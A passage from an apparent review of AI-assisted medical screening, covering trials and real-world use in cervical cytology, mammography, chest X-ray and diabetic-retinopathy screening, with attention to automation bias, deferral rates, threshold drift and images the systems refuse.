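Other explanations fit the 46 misses at least as well as automation bias does. Abnormal cells sometimes lay at the edge of a field, and a reader who sees only a few fields loses the context of the whole slide. Assisted cytoscreeners also read about 20 slides an hour instead of 9 and found the work more monotonous, which Kitchener and colleagues thought might have made them less vigilant. In the same exercise, the team found 31 slides on which the manual reader, who read the whole slide, had missed or misjudged abnormal cells and the assisted reader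 had not. By that comparison, assisted readers made about 15 more such errors than manual readers, and the machine's failure to show the cells explains about as much of the gap in detection as those extra errors do.

During the trial, a person still gave each cleared slide a rapid review of a minute or two. Reviewers flagged 26 slides as possibly abnormal, but none came from the four women with the most serious disease. The numbers are tiny, but on this evidence a quick human check of cleared cases may add little safety.

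The count of 10 missed cases is also a minimum, because women with two normal readings generally had no further examination, and any disease that both readings missed was not counted. The 8% loss from assisted reading may be specific to an older generation of machines. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which readers with deep-learning assistance had higher sensitivity than readers without it, about the same specificity, and much shorter reading times.

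### AITIC: two-thirds of mammograms with no human reading

The trial closest to true selective classification was AITIC, in which Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital and colleagues studied 31,301 women screened in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. It used the same software as MASAI. CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)* gives the registered plan, under which people would read only exams that scored above 7. Two radiologists with AI support read each of those exams, and the AI strategy labelled the rest normal. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI cleared 19,917 exams and radiologists read 11,384.

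Coverage was therefore 63.6%, and the workload fell by the same proportion. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the trial's report in *Nature Medicine*, gives a detection rate of 7.3 per 1,000 for the AI strategy and 6.3 for standard double reading, an increase of 15.2%. The call-back rate rose by 14.8% and failed its noninferiority test. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that it had passed.)

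The AI strategy raised the call-back rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, which meant about 220 more women called back, and found about 30 more cancers. That is roughly one more cancer for every seven extra call-backs, about the same yield as standard reading. Whether the extra detection justifies the extra call-backs depends on how a programme weighs a missed cancer against a needless call-back. Detection and call-backs both rose with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed about level with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. The workload fell by more than 60% with both types of image.

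The AI strategy can call back only women whose exams a person has read, so all of its roughly 1,720 call-backs came from the 11,384 deferred exams, about 15% of them. Standard readers called back about 1,500 women from all 31,301 exams. Even if all of those women were in the deferred group, they would make up only about 13% of it. Seeing only the odder-looking exams therefore did not seem to make readers less ready to suspect cancer, and with AI support they were, if anything, more ready to. Cancer was also more common in the exams they read, at about 2% compared with 0.7% across all exams.

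AITIC had a paired design, in which every exam went through both strategies in parallel. Each woman served as her own comparison, which makes a difference between the strategies easier to detect. The design was also safer for the women, because two radiologists working without AI read even the exams that the AI had cleared.

But the totals do not show how many of the 198 cancers that standard reading found were among the 19,917 exams that the AI strategy left unread. If there were five, the AI-supported readers must have found at least 35 cancers that standard reading missed in order to finish 30 ahead. If there were 15, they must have found at least 45. A hospital that stopped reading those exams would miss five women's cancers in the first case and 15 in the second. A simulation in Malmö with the same software, one of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, gives some idea of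 how many to expect. Clearing about half of 14,772 tomosynthesis exams would have meant missing 6 of the 127 cancers that double reading had found.

Cancers that the AI cleared and both standard readers missed are harder still to count, because they are found only if the woman later develops symptoms or has another exam. Following the women for two years would reveal many of these. It would not show how many of the cancers that only one strategy found would otherwise have become interval cancers, since doctors had already diagnosed them. MASAI, in which people read every exam, could compare interval cancers directly because each woman's exam went through only one strategy. It therefore provides the strongest evidence on missed cancers, and the same comparison isn't possible in the trial that left most exams to the AI.

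### Sorting exams or replacing a reader

A screening programme can save work by using AI to sort exams, as these trials did, or to replace one of the two radiologists. Sossavi and colleagues compared the two approaches in a meta-analysis of 13 studies with about 1.03 million exams. Sorting, which they call triage, left detection about the same as human reading (a ratio of 1.02) and cut call-backs by 11%. Replacing a reader also left detection about the same (0.98), but its effect on call-backs varied so much between studies that the average is not very informative.

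Only two of the 13 studies were prospective, and detection held steady under triage partly because designers had set their thresholds to keep sensitivity at its old level. The triage group also combined rule-out, decision referral and MASAI's allocation scheme, which differ greatly in how much they leave to the machine. The results look less consistent when the simulations in that group are compared with the two trials. All changes are relative to reading without AI, and MASAI's call-back figure is calculated from its detection rate and the share of call-backs that turned out to be cancer.

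| Setting and design | Evidence | Cancers detected | Call-backs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö, rule-out | Simulation | −5% | −22% |
| United States, rule-out | Simulation | −1% | −10% |
| Denmark, decision referral | Simulation | −2% | −19% |
| Germany, decision referral | Simulation | +3% | −8% |
| MASAI, allocation | Trial | +29% | +8% |
| AITIC, rule-out | Trial | +15% | +15% |

The simulations all predicted fewer call-backs, but both trials had more, although the rise in false positives in MASAI was not significant. A rule-out simulation only removes some of the radiologists' recorded call-backs, so it could hardly have predicted an increase.

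In both trials, the radiologists also had marks on the images, which the simulations did not include. The marks may account for much of the extra detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which a single radiologist read every exam and the AI only assisted. Detection rose by 13.8%, close to the increase in Córdoba, even though the AI cleared no exams, and call-backs did not change significantly. A programme that adopted the rule-out without the marks should probably not expect the same gain. Nobody has tested the two separately in a trial of this size, with one group using the rule-out alone and another using the marks alone.

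Sossavi and colleagues object to replacing a reader mainly because it may shift the work to other people, who must arbitrate when the AI and the remaining radiologist disagree. In two large simulations, the number of arbitrations roughly quadrupled. But in the more extreme of the two, an Australian study, arbitrations rose by about 15 for every 100 exams while first readings fell by 100, so the programme would still save considerable reader time unless each arbitration took as long as several readings. In ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish trial with 55,581 women, replacing one radiologist with AI reduced arbitrations by 21% and found slightly more cancers than double reading. The increase in the simulations may be largely due to thresholds that made the AI disagree with radiologists too often.

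### Other clinics and later years

A threshold that worked in one trial may perform differently elsewhere. Transpara's scores are meant to divide a screening population into tenths, so clearing every exam that scores 7 or less should clear about 70% of exams, but in Córdoba it cleared 63.6%. Standard readers in Córdoba also called back 4.8% of women, compared with 2.0% in MASAI's first analysis, and the same software may well have a different effect on readers who already call back more women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) notes that MASAI's four sites were all in southwest Sweden.

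Software updates can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of one program on Norwegian mammograms. The older version, 1.7, which MASAI also used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under the same MASAI rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist, from about 13% to 6.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers at the earlier screening, so under either version the rule would have sent more than half of these women's exams to a single reader.

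The trials provide the least evidence on how people read after years of working this way. MASAI enrolled women for 20 months and AITIC for 22. MAVARIC ran for three years, and the disagreements between manual and assisted reading were spread evenly over that time, so assisted readers apparently got neither better nor worse. But for most of the trial they also read whole slides by hand on the same days, which would have kept them in practice. Staff in a programme that had switched entirely to assisted reading would not get that practice.

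Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German sites that have used AI in routine screening since 2021. Once a programme runs every exam through the software, it no longer has unaided readings for comparison. It could keep some by sending a small random sample of exams, including low-scoring ones, to two radiologists who can't see the AI's output.

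## Radiology systems observed in use: deferral rates, shifting thresholds and reader workarounds

Germany's figures from routine screening include readings without AI, because radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the results of the study, PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women and involved 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from Vara, the Berlin company that had funded the 2022 simulation of decision referral.

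Vara's software scored every exam before anyone read it. In Vara's viewing program, low-scoring exams carried a "normal" tag in the worklist, which a radiologist could see before opening the images. If the radiologist judged a high-scoring exam normal, a safety-net alert appeared. Exams in between had no tag or alert. Two radiologists still judged every exam. An exam counted towards the AI group if at least one of the two had used Vara's viewer, and in 59% of those exams only one had.

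The software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, close to the 60% that its threshold was meant to produce, so a rule-out system with the same threshold would have had a deferral rate of 43.3%. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal, 99 seconds on exams with an alert and 30 seconds on exams with neither. The tag may not have caused much of that difference, because a plainly normal mammogram is quick to read anyway, and readings in the other viewers could not be timed. The average times (39 seconds for tagged exams and 67 for the rest) imply that tagged exams made up 59% of the AI group's exams but only about 46% of its reading time, so a rule-out system would remove a smaller share of the reading time than of the exams.

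In the AI group, 3,959 exams scored high enough for an alert, and radiologists saw the alert on 2,233 of them. They kept their judgment on 1,156 of these and changed it on the other 1,077, which led to 541 call-backs and 204 cancer diagnoses. Cancer was therefore found in 38% of these call-backs, compared with 14.5% of all call-backs in the group. PRAIM counts all 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed. That count is probably slightly too high, because an alert required only one radiologist to have judged the exam normal, and the other might have caught some of the cancers.

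Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, which the 2022 simulation did not account for. It is still unknown whether they were right. If the rejected alerts had contained cancer as often as the accepted ones, radiologists would have missed about 220 more cancers. The true number is probably well below that, since radiologists presumably accepted the more convincing alerts. The planned follow-up of two to three years should show how many of the women whose alerts were rejected later developed cancer.

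### Switching software for the harder exams

In feedback sessions, the PRAIM team learned that some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read all the exams the AI had tagged normal, which had a separate tab for quick reading, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The team had not expected the choice of viewer to depend on the AI's output.

Radiologists had practical reasons to use a viewer other than Vara's. For part of the study, Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images of an exam at once, which radiologists find helpful when something looks suspicious. Marks made in one program also did not display properly in another, so a radiologist who expected to discuss an exam with colleagues had good reason to use the same program as they did.

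This undermined the comparison, because suspicious exams collected in the control group. Radiologists also tended to leave Vara's viewer just when an alert might have helped them. In the control group, 3,140 exams scored high enough for an alert, but no radiologist saw one. Some control readings were also partly informed by the software, because a radiologist who switched programs when an exam had no tag already knew that the software had not rated it normal.

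The team had to replace its analysis plan, so it simulated the bias, tried several statistical methods on the simulated data and chose the only one that gave unbiased results with enough statistical power. This method, overlap weighting, first estimates the chance $e$ that an exam would be in the AI group, given its tag and the radiologists who read it. An exam in the AI group then gets the weight $1-e$, and one in the control group gets $e$. This gives the most weight to radiologists who used both viewers and little to those who nearly always used the same one.

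| Difference between the AI group and the control group | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | +8% | +17.6% |
| Call-backs | +16% | −2.5% |

After weighting, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a relative increase with a 95% confidence interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. The change in the call-back rate is surprising, because switching programs should have lowered the AI group's raw rate by giving that group more of the normal exams, yet the raw rate was higher. The radiologists who used Vara's viewer most must already have been more willing to call women back.

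The weighting seems to have worked, since a placebo analysis that should have shown no effect showed a difference of only 0.8%. But the weighting can correct only for the tag and the choice of radiologists. The bias would remain if a radiologist glanced at an untagged exam and changed programs because of what the image showed.

Detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women. In situ cancers accounted for about 0.6 per 1,000 of that increase, and the rise in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern here than in MASAI, where sensitivity improved for invasive cancers.

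### Cancers among the exams tagged normal

Both groups included exams that the software had tagged normal, but radiologists in the control group generally did not see the tag, so researchers can check for automation bias by comparing the groups.

| Exams tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
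| Women called back | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 exams | 1.3 | 2.3 |

At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found 36 cancers in these exams instead of 20. This shortfall is consistent with automation bias, since the radiologists saw the word "normal" before they saw the images and spent about 16 seconds on them. The PRAIM team suggests that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to discourage needless call-backs.

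The figures do not prove it, though. With only 45 cancers in total, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The counts are also unweighted, and the two groups had different mixes of radiologists and women. Elsewhere in the table, the AI group called back slightly more women with tagged exams than the control group did, which does not suggest that radiologists were dismissing tagged exams too readily. But the difference was much larger on untagged exams, where the AI group called back 9.2% of women and the control group 7.0%, so the tag may have discouraged callbacks in a group that was otherwise quick to make them. Interval cancers would provide better evidence, because if the tag made radiologists careless, more cancers should surface after tagged exams in the AI group than in the control group.

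Even if automation bias explains the whole gap, it accounts for about one missed cancer per 10,000 tagged exams. The team also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged exams, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and call-backs 15% lower. But this calculation removes only the 20 cancers that readers found in those exams, and the readers may already have been paying less attention. The control group gives a fairer estimate of the loss. Its 25 cancers in tagged exams were 2.1% of all the cancers it found, close to the 3% that the main configuration in the 2022 simulation allowed.

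The gain in detection came from the alerts, which led to 204 diagnoses. A programme could use these alerts while radiologists continued to read every exam, so the gain does not justify leaving exams unread.

In September 2026, Vara received a CE certificate, which products need for sale in the European Union, for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. Every other exam still goes to at least one radiologist. *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), published by Vara's investor VI Partners, cites PRAIM as important evidence for the certificate and says adoption depends on national guidelines. But The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that radiologists in PRAIM read every exam. PRAIM's direct evidence for unread exams is the recalculation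 above.

Vara gives much of the credit for the certificate to its monitoring system, ATMON, which tracks each site's threshold, mammography machines, call-back rate and detection rate. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full human reading. The EU AI Act will require human oversight of such devices from August 2028, according to The Next Web.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

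A study in London shows why a site would need such monitoring. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system that recommends whether to call a woman back, as a radiologist would. They set its thresholds on historical mammograms, mostly from 2016, and ran it on 9,266 new exams at two screening services in the winter of 2023–24. The system ran in the background and did not affect anyone's care.

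After about two weeks, the team found that the system was recommending far too many call-backs, and reset the thresholds.

| Call-back rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was a rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After the reset, the first service barely met this target, while the second was still more than five points above the first reader's rate.

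The system still distinguished cancers from normal exams about equally well on the old and new images, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both, but its scores had shifted relative to the cut-off. Newer mammography machines were one likely cause. In the older data, the system had recommended call-backs for 10.9% of women scanned on one manufacturer's newer model and 6.3% on its older one. The human readers had also changed since 2016 and were calling back fewer healthy women. A buyer who checked only the system's published accuracy would not have foreseen the problem.

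The team used call-back rates because they are quick to measure. The two services found only 73 cancers during the test, too few to show whether sensitivity had changed, and both the human and the AI figures varied widely from week to week. Call-back rates work well for detecting a threshold that has become too sensitive, because the extra work appears within days. Under a rule-out, the dangerous shift is towards lower sensitivity. If a new machine lowered every score slightly, the system would clear more exams, including some with cancer, and staff might notice only a lighter workload. A programme that uses rule-out should therefore treat a sudden rise in coverage as a warning.

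A hospital may also know about the problem and be unable to fix it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen that used a different company's software. The company advised recalibrating the software beforehand, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds from an earlier study at the same site. The software recommended calling back 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in the earlier study. It also could not read 10.4% of the exams it received, because they fell outside its intended use. These exams add to the human workload, although they were not handed to people because of a confidence threshold.

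### More arbitration, and what the arbiters did

Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI at five British services. Screening reads fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitration reads rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The team assumed that one arbitration read takes as long as five screening reads, which makes the overall saving in reading time 32.1%.

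That is still a large saving, but not all staff can do the remaining work. Some services use radiographers for screening reads but not for arbitration, so a service short of senior radiologists could see that shortage worsen even as its total workload fell. The increase in arbitration also depends on local rules. A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), found that arbitrations rose by 142% at a centre that arbitrates only disagreements, compared with 22% at a centre that already arbitrated every proposed call-back.

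Warren and colleagues had readers arbitrate real exams, a step that simulations usually leave out. They took past exams from 45,602 women, worked out which would need arbitration with and without the AI, and had 22 readers arbitrate all 8,732 of them in pairs. The archive also recorded which women later developed cancer, with more than three years of follow-up.

Before arbitration, the AI or the first human reader had flagged 44 of 136 interval cancers, while two human readers had flagged 21. After arbitration, 12 remained flagged in the AI arm and 8 in the human arm. Kelly and colleagues' simulation had predicted 17.7% more detected cancers before arbitration, but in Warren and colleagues' study the two arms had almost the same detection rate after human arbitration, 7.8 and 7.6 per 1,000.

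The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. This is the reverse of automation bias, but the arbiters also rejected 13 of the 21 interval cancers that human readers had flagged, so prejudice against the AI does not fully explain it. They had reason to be sceptical, since 11.8% of the healthy women in the AI arm had at least one vote for a call-back before arbitration. The AI had also marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose location was known. Rejecting a mark on healthy tissue is correct in itself, even if there is a cancer elsewhere in the breast.

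Earlier mammograms probably explain some of the other rejections. The AI analysed only the current images, but three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier ones, and arbiters often said that the earlier images had affected their decisions. In GEMINI too, the most common reason for rejecting an AI flag, given in 54% of cases, was that the area had not changed noticeably since the last mammogram. An unchanged area is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged.

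In the live part of GEMINI, radiologists reviewed all 1,345 exams that the AI had flagged but double reading had passed. They called back 55 women and found 11 cancers, about one for every 122 reviews. In PRAIM, the rate was one for every 11 alerts shown. Both arrangements detected roughly one additional cancer per 1,000 women. The difference in effort is mainly due to the thresholds, because the software in Aberdeen flagged 12.4% of exams for another look, while Vara's alert threshold picked out only 1.5%. Most of the extra reviews were short, with 63% taking no more than 30 seconds.

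### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Chest X-ray software reached full rule-out earlier. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a European certificate for ChestLink, which reports X-rays as normal without a radiologist when it is highly confident. The certification did not establish how much work the software would save.

Oxipit says ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of a department's daily reporting. An independent test, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, used X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. RSNA, the North American radiological society, reports that the software caught 99.1% of abnormal X-rays but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, a specificity of 28%. Those 120 made up 7.8% of all the X-rays.

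The two figures differ partly because they come from different patient populations. If a fraction $n$ of X-rays is normal and the software has specificity $s$, it correctly clears $n \times s$ of the total. In the Danish hospitals, 28% of patients had a normal X-ray and specificity was also 28%, which gives $0.28 \times 0.28$, or about 8%. In a Finnish primary-care study summarised by Oxipit, about 48% of X-rays were normal and specificity was 36.4%, which gives about 18%. Oxipit's range is plausible for a clinic with mostly healthy patients, but not for a hospital like the Danish ones.

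The Finnish study also reported a sensitivity of 99.8%, which may be somewhat too high. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* that experts in the Finnish study re-examined only the X-rays on which the software and the original report disagreed. If both had missed the same abnormality, the study counted the X-ray as normal.

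*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that, across studies of such software, thresholds with a sensitivity above 99% brought specificity down to between 28% and 67%. Schalekamp and colleagues tested a different product, from the company Lunit, on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. With a cautious threshold, the software cleared 314 X-rays and reduced the number for radiologists to report by 15%. Four of the 314 had findings that experts classed as urgent, including a mass near the root of the lung. The company's default threshold, which was designed for finding abnormalities rather than ruling them out, cleared 753 and reduced the number by 36%, but 28 of the 753 had urgent findings.

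Relaxing the threshold adds clearances that are riskier than the average error rate suggests. At the cautious threshold, one cleared X-ray in 79 had an urgent finding. Among the 439 X-rays that only the default threshold cleared, one in 18 did. The second figure is the relevant one for a hospital considering a looser threshold. Radiologists also miss findings. According to Schalekamp and colleagues, the original human reports in the Danish study caught 93.5% of critical abnormalities.

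Comparing these systems by selective risk can be badly misleading. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and estimated how many answers were correct and incorrect in most of them. The table combines their counts with those of Schalekamp and colleagues.

| Setting | Share of all X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared | Selective risk |
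|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 8.5% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Dutch hospitals, cautious threshold | 18.8% | 5.0% | 19.1% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| General population, India | 99.8% | 33.3% | 0.1% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, while the Danish system missed fewer than one in 100. The Indian system still had a far lower selective risk, because abnormalities were extremely rare in its data and common in the Danish hospitals. Selective risk also depends heavily on the definition of "normal". Of the 60 abnormal X-rays that the Dutch system cleared at the cautious threshold, 45 showed only findings that experts considered clinically irrelevant, such as a medical device.

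Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such software is ready for clinical use, but only two of the 11 studies were prospective. The larger was their own study in Moscow, in which the software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays. The review reports no false alarms for that study. Its counts imply that 45% of people who came for preventive X-rays had an abnormality, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The study seems to have counted every X-ray that the software did not clear as abnormal, which would guarantee a specificity of 100% however well the software performed. The review also mixes two measures of workload. For the Danish and Dutch studies, it gives the share of *normal* X-rays cleared (28% and 53%) as if it were the share of all X-rays.

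### Rules against it, and how to check unread cases

British hospitals cannot legally use ChestLink on its own. Nash and colleagues explain that the regulations on medical radiation require an identified human operator to sign off each report. The regulations also define a report as a clinical evaluation, which takes account of why the doctor asked for the image. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal, but software that processes only the image has no access to that history. Data-protection law also gives patients a right to opt out of significant decisions made by a machine alone. Many might opt out, since in a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

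Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot at Norway's Vestre Viken health trust in which ChestLink drafts reports on normal X-rays and radiologists review them. The trust hopes to drop the review and let ChestLink report autonomously once it has documented that the software is safe. No results appear to be public yet. The rate at which radiologists agree with the drafts will need careful interpretation, because a radiologist who has just read a draft calling an X-ray normal is not judging it independently. The trust could measure agreement more reliably by having radiologists report some of these X-rays without seeing the drafts.

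When human review ends, a hospital also loses its usual way of finding mistakes, comparing one reader's reports with another's. Nash and colleagues recommend that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has cleared. They expect little from incident reports, since staff report few problems with medical devices. They also suggest leaving some normal X-rays in radiologists' worklists, because people who see only abnormal images may lose their sense of what normal looks like. A hospital could do both by mixing the random sample into the ordinary worklist without labelling it.

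The sample has to be large. If radiologists check $n$ randomly chosen cleared cases and find no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about $3/n$. To show that the software wrongly clears fewer than one X-ray in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000 and find no errors. A busy hospital could do that over a year or so.

The same method would hardly work for mammograms. Radiologists in PRAIM's control group found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged exams, so a sample of 3,000 would probably contain at most one such cancer. A breast-screening programme that leaves exams unread would instead have to wait two or three years and match every cleared exam against later cancer diagnoses.

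## Eye and skin clinics: images the system refuses, and where those patients go

The software in Aberdeen could not process about a tenth of the mammograms it received, so people read those exams regardless of what they showed. Such refusals are often more common in eye screening. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can lead to blindness. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two to check for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy.

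A system might decline a photograph because the diagnosis is uncertain, or because the picture is too dark or blurred to judge. Chow's rule was designed for uncertain diagnoses, where a specialist looking at the same picture may make a better judgment. A specialist may not be able to judge a dark or blurred picture either, and the patient may need a new photograph, drops to widen the pupils or an examination in person.

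Eye-screening systems typically return "refer", "do not refer" or, if the image quality is too poor, "ungradable", with no separate result for an uncertain diagnosis. Designers deal with uncertainty by setting a low threshold for referral. For example, NaIA-RD, a system built for a hospital in Navarre, Spain, proposes referral once the estimated probability of disease passes 10% (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2024, *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence*).

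### Thailand: dim rooms and long journeys

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what Google researchers saw at eleven Thai clinics during eight months of visits to sites where nurses used the company's retinopathy system. Before the system arrived, nurses emailed most photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches and waited one or two weeks for results. The system could give a result during the patient's visit.

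The system had learned from high-quality photographs and rejected any that fell below a set standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the work of Beede and colleagues. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph that they thought showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. Editing is risky because the quality check is meant to stop the system from classifying images it may get wrong. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse described screening only 10 patients in two hours.

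*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the system on 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. The system caught 91.4% of vision-threatening disease, while the regional specialists who re-read every image as a safety check caught 84.8%. Specificity was almost the same. The system referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines suspected disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in Thailand.

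### Stanford: one bad photograph out of four

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, was the first of three retinopathy systems that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. It gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. In its main trial, it could grade 96.1% of the 900 participants, but staff gave pupil-widening drops to anyone whose first photographs failed. Stanford University's screening programme used no drops. Dow, Khan and colleagues, in *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, report that IDx-DR refused images from 446 of 1,222 visits there (36.5%).

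Each visit produced four photographs, two of each eye, and if one was inadequate the system rejected all four. Staff could try up to four times. If photographs failed independently, a final failure rate of 11% per photograph would be enough for the system to refuse 36.5% of visits. Refusal rates per image, like those from Thailand, therefore can't be compared directly with rates per patient.

IDx-DR found signs of disease in 19% of the visits it could grade, or about 147. The programme sent these patients and everyone whose images the system refused to an ophthalmologist, so about three-quarters of the referrals were due to poor image quality.

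Most of those trips were avoidable, because a retina specialist could read 88.1% of the refused photographs. The figure was 77.7% under a stricter test that required several specialists to agree. Dow and colleagues propose a hybrid workflow in which a specialist reads the refused and disease-positive photographs remotely, and only patients who still need an examination travel. Using the single specialist's figure, the number travelling because of image quality would fall from 446 to about 53. The specialist would read about 590 sets of photographs instead of 1,222, so the AI would still cut the reading by about half.

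Better photography helps too. *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of visits the system could grade rose from 62.3% to 71.2% after Stanford trained its staff and began reporting on how clinics used their cameras. The system still refused 29% of visits. Dilating drops would probably reduce this further, but some clinics lack the staff to give them or worry about side effects.

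The Thai nurses who thought rejected eyes were healthy were probably right more often than not. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable photographs again. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* looked at 799 American patients who had a full examination within a year of an ungradable photograph. Sight-threatening disease was not much more common among them than among other patients, though 2.6% had the most advanced form of retinopathy. Both sets of results include only patients who came back. An ungradable photograph is therefore weak evidence of disease, but clinics can't safely record it as normal.

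### Systems that refuse too little

A system can also accept photographs it should have refused. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested one in India that refused only four of 686 eyes. Human graders could not grade 50 of them, including 21 with a cataract, a clouding of the lens that hides the retina. None of the four eyes the AI refused had a cataract. If compared only by refusal rate, this system would look far better than the one at Stanford.

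There is no agreed standard for a gradable image. At 45 other Indian sites, Google's system refused 20.9% of patients' images and human graders refused 13.1%, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. In the Australian trial reported in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening* (Joseph, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the AI refused slightly fewer than people did, 13.4% against 15.6%. Ungradable rates varied even more among readers in one city programme, from 3% to 27%, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*.

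The largest comparison of systems comes from north-east London, where staff routinely widen patients' pupils. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on stored images from 201,438 screening visits. They were testing the systems' ability to rule out disease, so they counted any image a system could not assess as positive, which meant it would go to a person.

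The table shows four of the eight systems. The last column is calculated from the published sensitivities with and without the visits that human graders finally marked ungradable. There were roughly 5,600 of these visits, about 3% of the total.

| System | Visits left for people (deferral rate) | Referable disease caught | False positives among people with no retinopathy | Ungradable visits passed to people |
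|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 73% | 98.7% | 61.4% | about 84% |
| EyeArt | 48% | 98.2% | 26.4% | about 96% |
| Remidio | 28% | 87.0% | 8.6% | about 51% |
| MONA | 23% | 84.2% | 4.3% | about 36% |

EyeArt caught almost as much disease as NEC and left people with a third less work, so a higher deferral rate does not always make screening much safer. MONA would save the most work, but it would have cleared nearly two-thirds of the visits that human graders could not grade. The headline sensitivity figures leave those visits out, so a buyer would not see this problem there.

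The lower sensitivities are less alarming than they look, because most of the missed patients had mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina. All eight systems caught at least 95.8% of the most advanced disease. Among 18,887 patients with referable disease and good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 who needed urgent referral. These results offer no reassurance about the ungradable eyes, because nobody had established how much disease those eyes had.

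### Scotland and New Zealand

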